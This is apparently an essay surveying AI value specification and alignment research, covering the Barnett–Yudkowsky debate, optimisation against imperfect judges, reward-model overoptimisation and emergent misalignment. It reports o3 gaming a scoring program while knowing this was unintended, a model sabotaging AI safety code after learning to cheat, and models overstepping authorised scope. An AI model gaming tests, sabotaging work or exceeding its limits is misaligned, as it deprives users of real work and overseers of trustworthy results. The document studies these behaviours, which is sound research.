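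A critic answered that evolution already built the reward circuits that make such an upbringing work, and that developers would have to find an equivalent. Pope replied that people born blind lack every reward that depends on sight and still develop human values, so the circuits can't need very precise tuning. He claims only that rewards and learned values are related in a predictable way. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them endless reward and killed everyone else, so their values are not simply a desire for reward.

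### Barnett's argument about language models

In October 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March of that year, should make people more optimistic about specifying values. He distinguished three things:

- **Understanding:** somewhere inside, the AI represents what people value.
- **Identification:** people have a function they can query, which tells them how good any outcome is.
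- **Caring:** the AI acts to bring about outcomes that score well.

According to Barnett, MIRI's researchers had presented both identification and caring as hard. He thought GPT-4 was substantial progress on identification, because anyone could describe a situation to it and get a verdict about as good as an ordinary person's. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about those verdicts, or that alignment as a whole was easy.

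Yudkowsky answered that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He argued that because human values are complicated, people have to get something complicated into an AI's preferences, and getting it into the AI's predictions is not enough. He compared progress on prediction to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine.

A participant tried to restate Barnett's point in terms of length. Specifying human values once seemed to require a very long message, but it could now take a few lines of code that query GPT about what is good. Another participant objected that "dial a random phone number and ask" is just as short and solves nothing. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model inside the AI could follow the AI's reasoning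 as it happens.

The most useful reply for comparing ontologies with objectives is that a better world model shortens the description of the intended goal, but also those of unintended goals that would do equally well in training. To use invented numbers, suppose the intended goal takes 300 bits to describe with a poor world model and an unintended one takes 280, while with a better model they take 30 and 10. If training favours simple goals, so that each extra bit halves a goal's chances, the unintended goal is about a million (2^20) times more likely to be selected in both cases. A good ontology therefore makes the objective easier to state without making training any more likely to select it. Retargeting is attractive because it would avoid this competition between goals.

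Some participants asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. A model that gives helpful answers because of its training might have something like a preference for doing so. Another participant was willing to grant this but thought the question was whether the preference is robust. He said he would change his mind if there were language models that nobody could trick into misbehaving.

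### What the earlier texts claimed

The texts written before GPT-4 support part of each side's account. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that brings about whatever its user specifies. The user wants his mother out of a burning building, so he specifies that she be far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. He could forbid explosions, but then she might fall from a window. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish smaller than an entire human morality is safe.

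This is an argument about how much a specification has to contain, so Barnett is right that the essay presents specifying values as hard. In a preface added in May 2024, Yudkowsky says that the essay was never about what an AI could understand, and he is also right, because the device in the story understands nothing. If GPT-4 could be connected to the device to rule out every rescue it would condemn, the user's wish would be much shorter and probably safer. But it would still allow bad rescues that sound acceptable in the description the model receives.

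The abstract of Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* also changed over time. Soares originally wrote that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, but that "the fit between human intentions and formal specification could be poor". MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced the paper with that abstract, and MIRI published a revised version of the paper in May 2016. When Soares defended himself against Barnett in 2023, he quoted an abstract stating that a machine intelligent enough to understand its designers' intentions would not necessarily act on them. That sentence isn't in the 2015 abstract, so it presumably comes from the revision. The original wording fits Barnett's account better, and the later wording fits Soares's.

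MIRI's technical agenda calls writing out people's full intentions by hand implausible if not impossible, and adds that a system clever enough to work out those intentions would not pursue them just because it understood them. So before language models appeared, these researchers had described both the difficulty of specifying people's intentions and the separate problem of making a system care about them. Language models have since made it much easier to get a system that judges ordinary cases reasonably well.

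Soares doubts that this judge is in the right form to connect to a powerful optimiser. Barnett partly agrees, since he expects a human-quality specification could go badly wrong if a superintelligence took it to extremes. He hopes that many human-level AIs would help people solve that problem first.

### Choosing the highest score

A judge can be right about nearly all ordinary cases and still be a poor target for a planner, because the planner searches for the case with the highest score. Let V be an option's true value and E the error in the judge's estimate, so that the score is V + E. Suppose V and E are independent standard normal variables. If a planner could rank 1,000 options by V, the one it chose would be worth 3.24 on average.

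The actual planner sees only the scores, which have a variance of 2, so the highest score averages √2 · 3.24, or about 4.58. Value and error contribute equally to a high score, so the chosen option is worth half of that on average, or 2.29. This is about 30 percent less than the planner could have achieved with a perfect judge.

This loss is tolerable, and the outcome keeps improving as the planner considers more options. The result changes completely if large errors are more common. Under a Cauchy distribution, about one error in 16 is greater than 5, compared with one in 3.5 million under the normal distribution. The table gives the average true value of the option the planner chooses.

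| Options considered | Perfect judge | Normal errors | Cauchy errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.006 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.44 | 0.000006 |

With Cauchy errors, the highest score almost always belongs to the option with the largest error, and that option's true value is close to average. A planner that searches through 1,000 options therefore does worse than one that picks between two, though still no worse than chance, because value and error are unrelated in this example. The outcome can be much worse if raising the score uses up something people value, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem.

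Adversarial images show that a classifier can have large errors that people almost never meet by chance but that a search finds easily. In 2024 Thomas Kwa and colleagues directly tested the tails of the error distribution for several models that developers use to score language models' answers. The errors looked light-tailed, which is the favourable case, but the researchers warned that other sources of reward might have heavier-tailed errors.

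### Measurements of overoptimisation

Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then train a language model to score highly on it. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when this second step goes too far. People can't judge enough answers for this, so the researchers used one large reward model in place of human judgement and called its scores the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models on its outputs, then optimised answers to score highly on the smaller models.

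The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the score that the system was optimising continued to rise. When the system simply picked the best of n answers, the gold reward followed

R = d(α − βd).

Here α and β depend on the reward model, and d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from typical ones, with d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n when the best of n answers is chosen. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. It falls back to 0 when d = 4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 24 million.

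Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. In 2024 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. Some models began to get worse before finishing their first pass through the training data.

The scores in these experiments only approximate what people want. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described a case in which the model could evidently tell the two apart. OpenAI's model o3 manipulated the scoring in about 30 percent of its attempts at one set of research-engineering tasks. In one attempt, it found the answer that the scoring program had already calculated and returned that instead of doing the work. METR asked o3 ten times whether this was what the user intended, and it answered no every time. The model had a usable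 concept of the user's intention, but its training had not made that concept its objective.

One response is to stop relying on a single score. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. Suppose one scene in 10,000 contains a hazard, and a model assigns a 50 percent probability to driving into it. On a standard measure of prediction error, this adds 0.69 in that scene but only 0.00007 to the average over all scenes. The model would still score better than a safer one if it reduced the average error by 0.001 through better predictions of ordinary driving, because that improvement is 14 times as large.

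They propose to use many separate requirements, each with its own loss ℓ, its own distribution of situations D and a threshold τ for acceptable loss. Training then tries to minimise the probability that a randomly chosen requirement fails:

P(E[ℓ] > τ).

Once the car imitates people well enough, it gets no extra reward for imitating them better, so better imitation can't make up for hitting hazards. Developers can also leave some requirements out of training and check whether the model meets them anyway.

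Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate how much checking this takes. They score each failure by squaring the amount by which the loss exceeds its threshold, then compare the average score on the training requirements with the average on requirements in general. Their simplest method needs 3,506 new requirements and about 70,000 test cases to estimate the difference to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. This guarantee is still loose, because an average score of 0.1 could mean the model misses every requirement by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1.

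The thresholds are a sensible protection against overoptimisation. The guarantee covers requirements that developers draw at random from a chosen collection, but not requirements that nobody thought to include in it. Choosing that collection is a large part of specifying U.

### Emergent misalignment

There is better evidence that training can shift a model's behavior along a broad concept of good and bad, though most of it comes from making models worse. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of answers containing insecure code, with no mention of the security holes. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity, while the original model never did. On a broader set of questions, the trained model gave such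 answers about 6 percent of the time.

In a control experiment, the model was trained on the same insecure code, but the requests said it was for a computer security class. This model showed almost no broader misbehaviour, so the code alone wasn't responsible. The effect depended on what writing such code implied about the writer, and a network can respond to that only if it represents something like good and bad intentions. Yudkowsky called the finding possibly the best AI news of the year so far, because it suggested that many good qualities had become tied together in one central preference.

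In June 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after harmful training and found several features that had become more active. The most influential, which they called the "toxic persona", activates strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned model reduced them. Further training on only about 120 examples of secure code reduced the measured misalignment to zero.

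These experiments are the closest so far to retargeting a large model, since researchers changed the model's behaviour across many subjects by adjusting one internal feature. But that feature looks more like the kind of character the model portrays than a planner's goal. The quick recovery also restored behaviour that developers had already trained into the model, so it doesn't show that 120 examples could instil good values in a model that had never had them.

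In 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues showed that they could train a model to give bad medical advice without misbehaving elsewhere if they penalised changes in its other answers. Broad misalignment was therefore not inevitable, though it was easier to learn and more stable than the narrow kind.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a more realistic case, in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning and then began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 percent of trials. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations but not when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting reduced the other misbehaviour by 75 to 90 percent, even though the model kept cheating.

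How training changes a model therefore depends on how the model interprets what it is learning to do. Developers can use this to influence the model's values, but a model that looks good in conversation may still act badly when it has tools and a task.

### Misunderstanding a limit or ignoring it

Suppose a developer's internal tests show that a new model does not reliably stay within its authorised scope. When it oversteps, it may have misunderstood the limits of its task, or it may have understood them and gone ahead anyway.

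That result fits both explanations, which call for different remedies. If the model's concept of authorisation put the boundary in the wrong place, developers need to correct that concept, which belongs to Z. If the concept was already accurate, developers would instead have to change what the model pursues.

Developers could show a fresh copy of the model the record of each violation and ask whether the action was within scope, much as METR questioned o3. Wrong answers would suggest that the concept is at fault. Correct answers would be harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a violation when asked may not have considered the question while it was working.
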